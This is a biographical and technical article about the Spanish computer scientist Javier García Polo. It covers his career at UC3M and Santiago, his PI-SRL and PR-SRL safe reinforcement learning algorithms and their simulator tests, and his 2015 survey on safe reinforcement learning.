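# Javier García: career and research on safe reinforcement learning

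## His career in the public record

Javier García (full name Francisco Javier García Polo) is a Spanish computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. He is best known for "A comprehensive survey on safe reinforcement learning", written with Fernando Fernández and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2015. He did his doctoral work at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), and in 2023 the University of Santiago de Compostela appointed him to a tenured post.

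García Polo's doctoral thesis, *Aprendizaje por Refuerzo para la Toma de Decisiones Segura en Dominios* (2012), defines the basic terms of reinforcement learning in the usual way. An agent (a program, or a robot under its control) is in some state, picks an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. It aims for a high return, which is the total reward over a run, or episode, often with later rewards counted for less. With this discounting, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

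The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function R(s, a) for the expected reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The thesis's example is chess, where the position on the board is enough to choose a move, however the players got there. In the problems García studies, the agent starts without T or R, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain.

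The damage comes from exploration. A program learning to fly a helicopter can't yet predict which control movements will cause a crash, and a gust of wind can make even a seemingly sensible movement cause one. A large penalty for crashing can't prevent the first crash, because the program receives the penalty only after it crashes.

### From Leganés to Lugo

The oldest publication listed in García's thesis is a 2007 poster on simulated robot football, which he wrote with Fernández and the roboticist Manuela Veloso for a conference in Salamanca. The list has eleven items, all connected with the thesis. Fernández co-wrote them all and supervised the thesis, which covers tasks with continuous states and actions, and ways to have fewer accidents while learning.

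The exact date of García's doctorate is unclear. The thesis's title page is dated November 2012, but the page for the examiners' signatures and the date is blank in the repository copy. The computer science department's annual report, Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Memoria 2013* (2013), lists the thesis under 2013, with no day or month.

García finished the text in November 2012 and very probably defended it in 2013, though these documents don't give the exact day. Consorcio Madroño's *Garcia Guzman, Javier*, an entry in the research portal of a consortium of Madrid university libraries, lists three UC3M theses defended in June, July and December 2012. None of them is in the department's list for 2013, so that list seems to go by defence date rather than a later administrative step. A gap of a few months between title page and degree would not be unusual either. Fernández's own thesis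 has 2002 on the cover, and he received his doctorate in 2003.

García did his doctorate in the Planning and Learning Group (PLG), which started in 2003 as an offshoot of Scalab, an older UC3M group. Its main subject is automated planning, in which a program has a description of what each action does and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In reinforcement learning, the program has no such description and learns from experience. The group works on both and on mixtures of the two. Fernández leads it. His own thesis, *Aprendizaje por refuerzo en espacios de estados continuos* (Fernández Rebollo, 2002), supervised by Daniel Borrajo, was on reinforcement learning with continuous states. The title of García's thesis, ten years later, adds continuous actions and safety.

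Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's page for its Planning and Learning Group still lists García as a member. The page is undated, and at least one other person on it, Rubén Majadas, has since finished his doctorate. The page is good evidence that García belonged to the group at some point, but not that he has any position in Madrid now.

What he did for a living between the thesis and 2023 is the weakest part of the record. The best evidence is Consorcio Madroño's *Fernandez Rebollo, Fernando*, which has García on the team of three research projects at UC3M:

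- a national project on planning methods for social robots, from January 2019 to June 2022;
- a project on measuring how far a simulation resembles the real world, from May 2020 to August 2021, with money from the bank JPMorgan Chase;
- a project on malicious behaviour in reinforcement learning, from September 2021 to August 2022, also with JPMorgan money.

A project list of this kind can show that someone was on a team in certain months, but not their rank or contract, and absence from it means little. The team listed for an earlier national project, on "lifelong" technologies for social robots in the home (2016 to 2018), includes four UC3M researchers but not García, yet he co-wrote a 2017 conference paper on software for what looks like the same programme. The public record for 2013 to 2018 consists mostly of papers with UC3M colleagues. The bibliography site dblp lists both of his universities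 as affiliations under *Javier García 0001*, but without dates. His job title in Madrid and his start and end dates there remain unknown.

García may have spent time in Santiago before 2023. He published two papers, in 2017 and 2019, with Roberto Iglesias, who is now a Profesor Titular there, and two other co-authors, Miguel A. Rodríguez and Carlos Vázquez Regueiro. Both papers are about agents that pursue several objectives at once, a subject not closely related to the Madrid group's work at the time. He also published little with Fernández in those years, and the group's list includes only the 2015 survey between 2012 and 2018. A stay in Santiago would fit this evidence, but he could also have collaborated by email. Santiago's web pages on García include the 2017 paper but no earlier post.

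Spain's state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, published García's appointment on 4 October 2023. In the notice, *Resolución de 21 de septiembre de 2023* (2023), the rector of Santiago named ten people Profesor Titular de Universidad, a permanent civil-service post roughly equivalent to associate professor. The competition for the posts was announced that May. García's post is in computer science and artificial intelligence, in the Department of Electronics and Computing, and is the only one of the ten in Lugo, the university's second campus. An appointment of this sort takes effect when the person formally takes up the post, for which the notice allowed twenty days, so García's probably took effect in October 2023, but the notice doesn't give the exact day.

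García teaches on two degrees, according to the Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's staff page, *Francisco Javier Garcia Polo*. In robotics he teaches aerial robotics, intelligent agents and a third-year course listed on the English page as "automata learning". In business and technology he teaches web and mobile applications and "automatic learning for business". "Automatic learning" is a literal translation of *aprendizaje automático*, the Spanish for machine learning, and "automata learning" is probably a mistranslation of the same term. The business courses fit his earlier work on a business simulator, which dates back to at least 2010. The page doesn't give the dates when he began teaching these subjects.

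### Collaborators

Fernández is by far García's most frequent co-author. The Planning and Learning Group's page *Fernando Fernández* lists 26 publications with García, dated from 2009 to 2026, the latest more than two years after García's move to Santiago. It leaves out the 2007 poster and a 2011 conference paper on safe reinforcement learning. Their joint work covers nearly every subject García has worked on, including safety, robots and finance. The page for Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's intelligent systems group, *Grupo de Sistemas Inteligentes*, lists 25 publications with Fernández. Their titles match García's publications, which suggests that García now belongs to that group.

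Manuela Veloso worked with García only briefly, early in his career. She was at Carnegie Mellon University, where Fernández had been a postdoctoral fellow in 2004 and 2005. After the 2007 poster, the three of them published one journal article, in 2010, on "probabilistic policy reuse", a method in which an agent facing a new task sometimes follows a policy it learned on an old one. García and Fernández returned to the idea in a 2019 paper on safety.

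With Daniel Borrajo the work was mostly planning. There is a book chapter on robot football from around 2010, and then a run of papers on freight transport that combines several kinds of vehicle: a conference paper in 2011, a journal article in 2013 and a chapter in 2016 on a planning tool called TIMIPLAN, which Consorcio Madroño has in Borrajo's entry. (Fernando Borrajo, García's co-author on the business simulator between 2010 and 2012, is a different person.)

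Ángel García Olaya co-authored all three of those transport publications. He is an associate professor at UC3M, and the Planning and Learning Group's *Angel García-Olaya* lists his interests as classical planning and robotics. He and Javier García worked together again from 2017 to 2021, on robots that help doctors assess elderly patients.

García and Fernández supervised Rubén Majadas's doctoral thesis on adversarial reinforcement learning, the study of attacks on learning agents. Majadas defended it on 17 July 2024, and the three published together from 2020 to 2024. His thesis is the only one in Fernández's portal entry that lists García as a supervisor.

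Of the collaborators named here from outside the Madrid group, only Roberto Iglesias has continued to work with García. They followed their 2017 and 2019 papers with a 2024 workshop paper on federated learning for robots, in which several machines train a shared model without pooling their data, and a 2025 journal article on applying what an agent has learned in one control task to another. Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's list of their joint work includes only two of these four papers, which shows that such lists can be incomplete.

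### Papers under the wrong García

García signs most of his papers "Javier García". Many people in Spain have that name, including several who have been at UC3M, and publication indexes mix them up.

The dblp entry had 46 items in May 2025. Seven of them are almost certainly someone else's. They date from 2005 to 2014, are about managing software projects and processes, and all have Antonio de Amescua as a co-author. Amescua and several of the other co-authors appear often in the portal entry of Javier García Guzmán, a software engineer at UC3M. García Guzmán also helped to supervise the doctoral theses of some of those other co-authors. None of these people appears in the publication list of García's own thesis. The portal's records are partial and don't list the seven titles under García Guzmán, so the evidence is limited to co-authors and subject matter, but it is strong.

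Without those seven, 39 items remain. Five are preprints, and three of those are versions of papers that dblp also lists as journal or conference publications. That leaves 36 separate works up to May 2025. The true number is higher because dblp lacks the 2007 poster, the 2024 workshop paper and some book chapters.

The university portals also contain errors. The Madrid portal lists both García Polo and García Guzmán on two robotics papers from 2018, while dblp lists a single Javier García. The subject and co-authors suggest that he is García Polo, so the portal has probably listed one man as two. It also credits the robot football chapter to Jesús García Herrero, although García's thesis lists "Javier García" as the chapter's first author. The Universidade de Santiago de Compostela portal credits Javier García with a 2002 paper on "recursive classifiers" from an information theory conference.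 The paper is five years older than anything else in his name and has no visible connection with the rest of his work, so it is probably by another García.

Initials don't reliably identify him either. The department's report for 2013 lists his thesis under "GARCIA, F.J." It uses the same label for his transport article with Borrajo and for the foreword to a journal issue about information systems, which appears to be by someone else. The entries under "GARCIA, J." include software engineering work with Amescua and work on radar tracking for air traffic control. Co-authors are a better guide to García's publications than his name, and a García paper co-written with Fernández is almost always his.

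## Experiments on learning without accidents

García Polo's thesis addresses its two aims in turn, first coping with large continuous tasks and then reducing damage during learning. All the experiments ran in simulators.

### Large spaces and a business game

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning keeps a table of the return the agent expects from each action in each state. Continuous variables make the table infinite. Rounding them doesn't help much, since ten variables rounded to ten values each give ten billion states. One task in the thesis, a simulated octopus arm, has 82 state variables and 32 action variables.

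García's main solution is G-VQQL (Generalized Vector Quantization for Q-Learning). The program first records the states and actions that come up while an existing behaviour, random or competent, runs in the task. A clustering algorithm then picks a small set of typical states and a small set of typical actions. The agent treats each state as the nearest typical one and chooses only among the typical actions, so an ordinary table is enough. For a car-parking task, García used 64 states and 32 actions, giving a table of 2,048 entries. Grouping causes abrupt jumps at the borders between groups. It can also break the Markov property, because two states in the same group may lead to different places.

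García tested G-VQQL against people in SIMBA (SIMulator for Business Administration), a commercial teaching game in which players run competing virtual companies. Each step is a quarter of a year, and the player makes decisions such as selling prices and advertising spending. In each of two simulations, G-VQQL agents ran two companies, the game's own pre-programmed agents ran two, and teams of four students ran two. The G-VQQL companies made mean profits of 4.94 and 4.53 million euros. The student teams made 3.92 and 2.28 million, and the pre-programmed agents made about 1.9 million both times.

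García calls these results promising but warns that he cannot generalize to human players from two simulations with two human teams in each. The students' results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of about a million euros. An expert who studied the agent's play found that it kept to one strategy in one part of the market throughout, and thought a more varied approach might do better.

### How PI-SRL works

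García and Fernández presented their safety algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), at an IEEE symposium in Paris in 2011, in "Safe Reinforcement Learning in High-Risk Tasks through Policy Improvement". "Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning", their 2012 journal paper, describes it in full (the open-access copy is dated 2014). PI-SRL needs a baseline behaviour, meaning an existing policy that is safe enough but not very good.

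The thesis explains PI-SRL with two helicopter pilots. A novice flies and tries small variations on familiar manoeuvres. When an unfamiliar situation arises, the expert beside them takes the controls, returns the helicopter to a stable position and hands the controls back. The novice notes what the expert did, and may in time fly better than the expert. The novice represents the learning agent, and the expert represents the baseline behaviour.

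The agent's memory is a list of cases. Each case holds a state sⱼ, an action, and an estimate V(sⱼ) of the return that follows from that state. The risk function depends only on the distance d from the current state s to the stored states:

ϱ(s) = 0 if minⱼ d(s, sⱼ) < θ, and ϱ(s) = 1 otherwise.

A state with risk 0 is "known" and a state with risk 1 is "unknown". The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the summed squared differences between the variables), and the formula does not include crashes.

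PI-SRL starts by copying the baseline. A copy made by storing everything the baseline did still crashed continually after 100 helicopter episodes and 600,000 stored cases. García and Fernández think small differences between the copy's actions and the baseline's add up until the copy is far from anything in its memory. In PI-SRL, the copy therefore acts when the state is known. The baseline acts only when the state is unknown, and its action is stored as a new case. New cases come from states that the copy's own errors lead to, which is probably why a memory limit of about 50,000 cases was enough for the helicopter.

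Once the copy works, the agent runs it for a while and averages the returns that followed each stored state, which gives the values V. Then it starts to improve on the baseline. Each episode goes like this:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus a small random change, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back in a known one.
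3. When the episode ends, the algorithm ignores it unless its return came within a margin Θ of the best so far.
4. From a good episode, the algorithm stores the unknown states with the baseline's actions. For each known state it computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the old estimate. If δ is positive, the action just tried replaces the stored one.

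The user has to choose four numbers. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states in a run of the baseline. They estimate η, the maximum number of cases, from how widely the baseline's runs scatter; above this maximum, the algorithm deletes the least-used cases. They set Θ to 5% of the best return. For the risk parameter, σ, they advise starting at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage is high. This is awkward for a safety method because a user may find the safe limit only by exceeding it.

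### Four tests

| Task | State and action variables | What counts as a failure | Episodes | Baseline's mean return per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 and 1 | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | 500 | 4.75 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 and 1 | Pole leans more than 12°, or cart is more than 2.4 m off centre | 12,000 | 9,292 |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 and 4 | A crash | 5,000 | −78,036 |
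| SIMBA | 12 and 10 | Bankruptcy (losses above 10% of net assets) | 100 | 5.24 million euros |

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods and averaged ten runs of each. One, an evolutionary algorithm by José Antonio Martín and Javier de Lope, evolves neural networks from a starting population that includes copies of safe policies. It had won the helicopter event at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The other, by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, learns the probability ρ(s) of ending in a failure and maximises ξV(s) − ρ(s), so a small ξ makes the agent cautious.

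In car parking, PI-SRL earned its highest total return, 3,053, at σ = 9 × 10⁻². The baseline's average would give about 2,375 over the same 500 episodes. But at that setting the car hit something 78.8 times per run, or in nearly one episode in six. At σ = 9 × 10⁻⁴ it hit nothing but hardly improved, and at 9 × 10⁻¹ it had more collisions and a lower return. The evolutionary method eventually reached similar returns with more collisions, and Geibel and Wysotzki's method kept driving the car into the wall when ξ was set high. PI-SRL therefore had a better trade-off between return and collisions than either method, though it still had many collisions at the setting with the highest return.

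In pole balancing, PI-SRL also had higher returns and fewer failures than the evolutionary method at σ = 9 × 10⁻⁵. Its failures became rarer over time, with 126 in the first 4,000 episodes of the plotted runs and 117 in the remaining 8,000. The task helps because the reward is highest with the pole upright and the cart in the middle, so better policies are also further from failure. The same is true of hovering but not of parking, where PI-SRL replaced the baseline's long route around an obstacle with a shorter one on the other side.

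PI-SRL got the highest return in every task except the helicopter. There, the evolutionary method scored −7.13 × 10⁷ in total and PI-SRL −7.57 × 10⁷, though PI-SRL crashed much less often. At σ = 9 × 10⁻⁴, PI-SRL never crashed and scored −18.01 × 10⁷. García and Fernández call that performance weak, but it averages about −36,000 per episode, less than half the baseline's loss, and is arguably the paper's best result for anyone who must avoid every crash.

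In SIMBA, PI-SRL had the highest total return of the three methods, 6,693.58, at σ = 90, with a few bankruptcies. It had no bankruptcies at σ = 9 and below. Geibel and Wysotzki's method did badly because too few of its companies went bankrupt for it to learn what leads to bankruptcy. In this task, the copy of the baseline earned less than the original, 4.02 million euros per episode compared with 5.24 million.

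García and Fernández also started the helicopter's improvement phase from three other policies, all at the high setting σ = 9 × 10⁻³:

- A near-optimal policy (−13,940 per episode) didn't get worse, and seemed to improve slightly.
- A poor policy that crashed now and then (−91,724) still led to a near-optimal one, with more crashes on the way than a safe start.
- A very poor policy that crashed in nearly every episode (−108,548) improved somewhat and then got stuck, after many more crashes.

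PI-SRL's failure totals leave out any collisions that happened while the safe baselines for parking and pole balancing were being produced. According to an appendix to García Polo's thesis, those baselines came from G-VQQL, which collected its data by acting at random and took no account of accidents. The 2012 paper calls the pole-balancing baseline "hand-made", but gives the same return for it. The helicopter and SIMBA baselines came with the software, so this omission doesn't affect their totals.

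### Does unfamiliar mean dangerous?

PI-SRL assumes that a state is dangerous if it is far from everything in memory and safe otherwise. When an unfamiliar state is harmless, this assumption only slows learning, because the baseline takes over unnecessarily.

A dangerous known state is a much bigger problem, because the agent makes its random changes in known states. García and Fernández assume that no known state is a failure state, but the algorithm doesn't check this. They concede that if the known region borders the dangerous one, the agent's exploration will often lead to an accident. They suggest adding a mechanism to detect known states that can lead directly to a failure.

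The method also depends heavily on the distance measure. Euclidean distance adds up differences in metres, metres per second and angles as if they were the same kind of quantity. In the helicopter task, a tilt of more than 30° counts as a crash. The simulator records tilt as part of a quaternion, a way of writing rotations in which 30° comes to about 0.26, which is less than the task's θ of 0.3. So unless García and Fernández rescaled the variables, a stored case of level flight would make a helicopter at the crash limit "known", provided that the other variables matched. This may not have mattered in the tests, since the stored states were far from the limits from the start, but it shows that distance can be a poor measure of danger. García and Fernández kept to tasks in which earlier researchers had used Euclidean distance successfully, and the thesis proposes learning a suitable measure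 for each task as future work.

The method also works only if nearby states need similar actions, similar actions have similar effects, and the baseline can rescue the agent. García and Fernández require only that the baseline's action in an unknown state be safer than a random one, but such an action could still crash a helicopter close to the ground.

For tasks with discrete states, *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) instead estimates a new state's risk from its similarity to known risky states, not its distance from familiar ones. This wouldn't confuse novelty with danger, but the agent must have some risky states to compare with. Geibel and Wysotzki's method requires even more, because it learns about failures by having them. The best argument for PI-SRL's cruder assumption is that the method can start without any accidents.

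In a parking experiment, García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the steering after the copying phase. They also set σ to 0 so that the agent would not experiment. The agent could still fall back on the baseline, but it kept hitting the wall, and with still more noise it crashed in every episode. The same problem could occur when a real machine differs from its simulator.

Ten SIMBA runs of 100 episodes each without a bankruptcy are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true bankruptcy rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 episodes. This bound is rough because the policy changes as it learns. It also applies only to SIMBA, not to real companies. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2019) acknowledge that a policy that is safe in simulation could have catastrophic results in the real world.

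### Policy reuse and a graded risk function

The 2019 paper mainly addresses late handovers in PI-SRL, which switches to the baseline only after the agent has crossed the threshold θ, when a crash may already be unavoidable. García and Fernández wanted the baseline to take over more and more often as the agent approaches the threshold.

They took the mechanism from probabilistic policy reuse, which Fernández and Veloso introduced in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006). At each step the agent follows an old policy with probability ψ, and otherwise follows its new policy with an occasional random action. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Inter-Task Transfer Learning* (2010), Fernández, García and Veloso extended the method to tasks with different states and actions by mapping one task to the other. They tested it on versions of Keepaway, a simulated robot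 football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another.

The new algorithm, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), replaces the old policy with the baseline and ψ with the risk function. It draws only indirectly on the 2010 paper, which García co-wrote. García and Fernández don't cite that paper for the reuse technique, but cite the 2006 paper and Fernández and Veloso's *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (2012). They also don't need the mapping, since the baseline and the learner work on the same task.

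PR-SRL does adopt the graded risk function that the thesis left for future work, with two changes. With d now standing for the distance to the nearest stored case, the function is

ϱ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + eˣ), where x = k(d − θ)/θ + 1.

The thesis has the same S-shaped curve without the "+ 1". The extra term moves the curve to the left, so the baseline steps in earlier. (The formula printed in the 2019 paper has the opposite sign, which would move the curve to the right. The version here follows the authors' description.) At the edge of the known region, the baseline acts with probability 0.73 for any k, compared with 0.5 on the thesis's curve. Further in, the probability depends strongly on k. In a state identical to a stored one, the baseline acts half the time if k = 1, but less than 1% of the time if k = 6.

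The other change is in how the agent uses the risk value. The thesis proposed averaging the baseline's action and the agent's own, weighted by risk. PR-SRL instead picks one of the two at random, choosing the baseline's with probability ϱ(s). This seems safer when there is an obstacle ahead, because averaging a left turn and a right turn can send the agent straight into it.

García and Fernández tested PR-SRL on the helicopter and SIMBA, again with ten runs of 5,000 and 100 episodes respectively. With k at 1, 3 or 6, PR-SRL had no failures in either task. At k = 6 its returns were similar to PI-SRL's, and at k = 12, where the curve is close to the old all-or-nothing step, failures reappeared. Without the curve's shift to the left, the helicopter crashed at some settings that were otherwise safe. At k = 12, the shift cut the number of unknown states that the agent treated as known from about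 122 to 47 per 6,000-step episode.

The new algorithm also drops the copying phase and starts with an empty memory, so the baseline controls all of the flight at first. In a separate test on PI-SRL, leaving out that phase made little difference to the final return or the number of crashes. The improvement in safety therefore probably comes from the graded handover.

These results are better than those of 2012, partly because García and Fernández took σ from their earlier experiments, where they had already found which value gave PI-SRL its best return. The crashes that went into finding it aren't counted against PR-SRL. They recognise the problem, and advise raising k in small steps at a low σ before changing σ itself. PR-SRL also needs a safe baseline to avoid crashes entirely. In the helicopter task, when they used baselines that crashed sometimes or constantly, PR-SRL still crashed, though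 far less than PI-SRL. Both papers leave trials on real machines to future work.

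## The 2015 survey and his view of safety

While García was developing PI-SRL, other researchers used "risk" to mean different things, including a variable return, a poor worst-case outcome and a crash. García and Fernández (2015) brought this work into one classification in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They submitted the 44-page article in December 2013, revised it in November 2014 and published it in August 2015.

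The survey builds on an eight-page section of García Polo's thesis. That section divides earlier work into methods based on the variance or worst case of the return, methods that learn to recognise failure states, and methods that rely on an expert. The survey keeps the thesis's three ways of using an expert and some of its examples. It adds groups for explicit constraints, for tasks with uncertain transition probabilities, and for exploration steered by a measure of risk. The thesis reviews the faults of existing methods to justify a new one, whereas García and Fernández wrote the survey to give newcomers a place to start.

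### A broad definition

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return when it also matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. The "and/or" makes this definition very broad. It covers both a helicopter program that crashes a hundred times in a simulator before flying safely and one that never crashes. It also covers a trading program that gives up some profit for steadier results, since risk in the survey need not be physical.

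The definition doesn't specify what counts as "reasonable" or who sets the constraints. It also assumes the reward is well chosen, so an agent could satisfy the definition while pursuing a bad goal. And it doesn't quite fit the survey itself, because some of the methods covered don't maximise expected return.

### Changing what the agent optimises

An ordinary learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E(R). One half of the classification covers methods that replace E(R) with another objective or limit which policies the learner can choose.

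Under the worst-case criterion, the agent judges a policy by the worst run w that it could produce:

maximise min R(w), over all runs w possible under the policy.

Heger's Q̂-learning, from 1994, is an example. Standard Q-learning moves its estimate for each action gradually towards new results. Heger's version keeps the lowest value so far:

Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)], with the max taken over the next actions a′.

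The estimate can only fall, so a single bad outcome lowers it permanently, however rare that outcome is. Gaskett tested the method in a small world with a cliff and found that such pessimism could do more harm than good. In a variant of the criterion for agents that don't know the transition probabilities exactly, the agent considers a set P of possible models and maximises the lowest expected return among them, min E(R | p) for p in P.

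Risk-sensitive criteria trade return against risk. The survey gives two forms:

- maximise (1/β) log E(e^(βR)), which for small β is roughly E(R) + (β/2)Var(R);
- maximise E(R) − βω, where ω is some measure of risk.

The agent is cautious when β is negative in the exponential form or positive in the weighted sum. The survey's general definition gives only the positive convention, which contradicts its exponential formula. Geibel and Wysotzki's method is a weighted sum in which ω is the probability of failure. Other researchers use the variance as ω, but then the agent avoids surprisingly good results as well as bad ones.

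Under the constrained criterion, the agent has to

maximise E(R) subject to hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every constraint i,

where hᵢ is a quantity such as the variance of the return and αᵢ is its limit. Moldovan and Abbeel, for example, allow only policies that keep a way back to the starting state with at least a chosen probability. A crashed helicopter has no way back. Abe and colleagues reported on a constrained system in actual use at New York State's tax department, where the constraints were legal rules, business rules and limited resources.

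A small remaining group uses measures from finance. In a portfolio test by Castro and colleagues, an agent that maximised the Sharpe ratio, which compares the return with its standard deviation, rarely bought the riskier asset.

The choice of criterion can change which policy is best. In a made-up example, policy A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 4 and its variance is 324. Policy B always returns 3.

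| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 3 | A |
| Worst case | −50 | 3 | B |
| Expected return minus 0.01 × variance | 0.76 | 3 | B |
| Exponential form with β = −0.01 | 2.1 | 3 | B |
| Expected return, with at most a 5% chance of a loss | Over the limit (10%) | 3 | B |

The last three results depend on numbers that someone has to choose. A would win again with a variance penalty below about 0.003, or with a 10% limit on the chance of a loss.

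The table also depends on the agent knowing the odds. An agent that starts with no knowledge of them has to try A to find out about the −50, and there is a 35% chance that its first ten tries all return 10. Until the first loss, A looks better by every criterion in the table. García and Fernández likewise object that most methods that change the objective require the agent to encounter danger repeatedly before it learns to avoid it.

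### Changing how the agent explores

The other half of the classification keeps the objective and changes how the agent gathers experience. García and Fernández argue that in high-risk tasks an agent can't avoid every accident without some knowledge from outside. They describe three sources of such knowledge, and a fourth approach that does without it:

- The agent can start with prior knowledge. Martín and de Lope's evolutionary method does this. The weakness comes later, when exploration leads to states that this knowledge doesn't cover.
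- It can learn from demonstrations. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher controlling a helicopter, learned a model of its dynamics from the recordings, and worked out a policy inside that model before trying it on the real system. The quality of the demonstrations limits the result.
- A teacher, either a person or a program, can give advice during learning.
- The agent can use a measure of risk to choose what to try. Gehring and Precup give each action a "controllability" score C(s, a), which is low when outcomes keep differing from predictions. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wC(s, a), where w sets the weight of the score. This offers no protection until the agent has learned the scores.

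The survey divides teacher advice by who starts the exchange. In Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asks for help when all its options look about equally good, which is a poor signal in a maze because that is true almost everywhere. The agent also asks for help in PI-SRL and PR-SRL. The survey credits PR-SRL to a 2013 paper, so the idea is at least six years older than the 2019 article about it. In other methods, the teacher decides when to step in. Vidal and colleagues gave a person a wireless joystick with a button that punished a robot and handed over the controls. Rosenstein and Barto combine the agent's and teacher's actions as k × the agent's + (1 − k) × the teacher's, which is close to what García had proposed in the thesis for a graded risk function.

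The boundaries between the groups aren't sharp. García and Fernández acknowledge that changing the objective also changes how the agent explores, and that Gehring and Precup's method would belong in the other half of the classification if controllability became a constraint.

### How the authors compared the methods

A table in the survey has 30 entries, some of them covering several papers. Of these, 21 are "model-free", meaning that the agent learns without building a model of the task. Only nine had been applied to tasks where both the states and the actions were continuous or numerous. A literature review like this can show what people have tried, under what assumptions, and what is missing, but not which method is safest. García and Fernández ran no new experiments, and the original tests used different tasks and different meanings of risk. They say that this variety makes a common benchmark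 difficult to design. They don't explain how they searched for papers, so it's hard to check how comprehensive the survey is.

They therefore compare the methods by arguing which problems each one suits. They use a grid world from Geibel and Wysotzki to show the limits of variance and the worst case as measures of risk. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and 21% of its moves go in a wrong direction. Entering an error state ends the episode without a penalty. A policy that heads straight for an error state has no more variance than one that heads for a goal, and every policy has the same worst case, so neither measure separates safe policies from dangerous ones. A penalty for error states would help an agent that maximises expected return, but the worst case would still be the same for every policy.

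García and Fernández's other main concern is timing. An agent that has learned a risk function can detect danger well ahead, but it needs a lot of bad experience to learn that function. An agent that asks for help is protected from the first step but may ask too late, as in PI-SRL. They suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would ask a teacher for help in unfamiliar states while it learned Geibel and Wysotzki's failure probability, and would later use that probability to avoid danger in advance.

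They also suggest keeping the failure probability separate from the estimates of return, to test whether risk should affect the agent's objective or only its exploration. They call for more work on models of the task, so that an agent can predict what an action will do before taking it, and on risk measures that work in any task. Their example of such a measure is how well the agent knows a state. This is the idea behind PI-SRL, their own approach, so their judgment of it deserves some caution.

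The survey also warns that knowledge from one task may not carry over to another, and that what a robot learns in simulation often fails in reality. Both problems depend partly on how similar two tasks are, which is the subject of a later review by García, Álvaro Visús and Fernández, *A Taxonomy for Similarity Metrics Between Markov Decision Processes*. Two Markov decision processes can differ in their states, actions, transition probabilities or rewards, so there are many ways to measure their similarity. ML Anthology lists the review under 2022, and the Planning and Learning Group lists it in volume 111 of the journal *Machine Learning*. It appeared the year after García's JPMorgan-funded simulation project ended, and may well have resulted from that project.

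### What later reviews kept

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the 2015 survey's definition the most generic in the literature and repeat it almost word for word in their own, adding that the system must have the right objective and a way for humans to intervene. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, prefer a narrower definition, in which the agent maximizes performance while satisfying safety constraints in both training and deployment. Read strictly, this would exclude a program that crashes in training and is safe only afterwards.

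The classification survives mostly as background. In their April 2026 revision, Kushwaha and colleagues still set out its two halves and the four groups of objectives, but they concentrate on the constrained criterion, which they call the "prevalent formalism" of recent years. Its usual form has also changed. Most of the constraints in the 2015 survey concern the return itself, such as a minimum mean or a maximum variance, and García and Fernández saw that these wouldn't suit every task. The newer form has a separate cost c for unsafe behaviour and a limit d:

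maximise E(Σ γᵗrₜ) subject to E(Σ γᵗcₜ) ≤ d.

A common way to solve this is to train the agent on r − λc while adjusting the penalty λ, raising it when the expected cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. The 2015 survey already describes this kind of conversion, known as a Lagrangian method. The agent can still break the limit while λ is adjusting, and even a perfect solution controls only the average cost. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore treat limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum force in a robot's joints, as a separate and harder problem.

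Other reviews have replaced the classification. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, organise the field around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data that takes, what the applications are, which benchmarks to use and what problems remain. They criticise earlier surveys, including García and Fernández's, for not analysing how much data the methods need. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods For Nonstationary Environments*, reviews methods for agents that keep learning while their surroundings change, and groups the methods by the mechanism that keeps the agents safe.

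The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has sections on shields, which block unsafe actions, and control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a safe region. Neither is a category in the 2015 survey. The chapter also covers recovery policies, which take over when the agent gets into trouble, much as the baseline does in PI-SRL.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cite the survey, the latter alongside newer reviews. These citations show that researchers still know the survey, but not that they rely on its classification.

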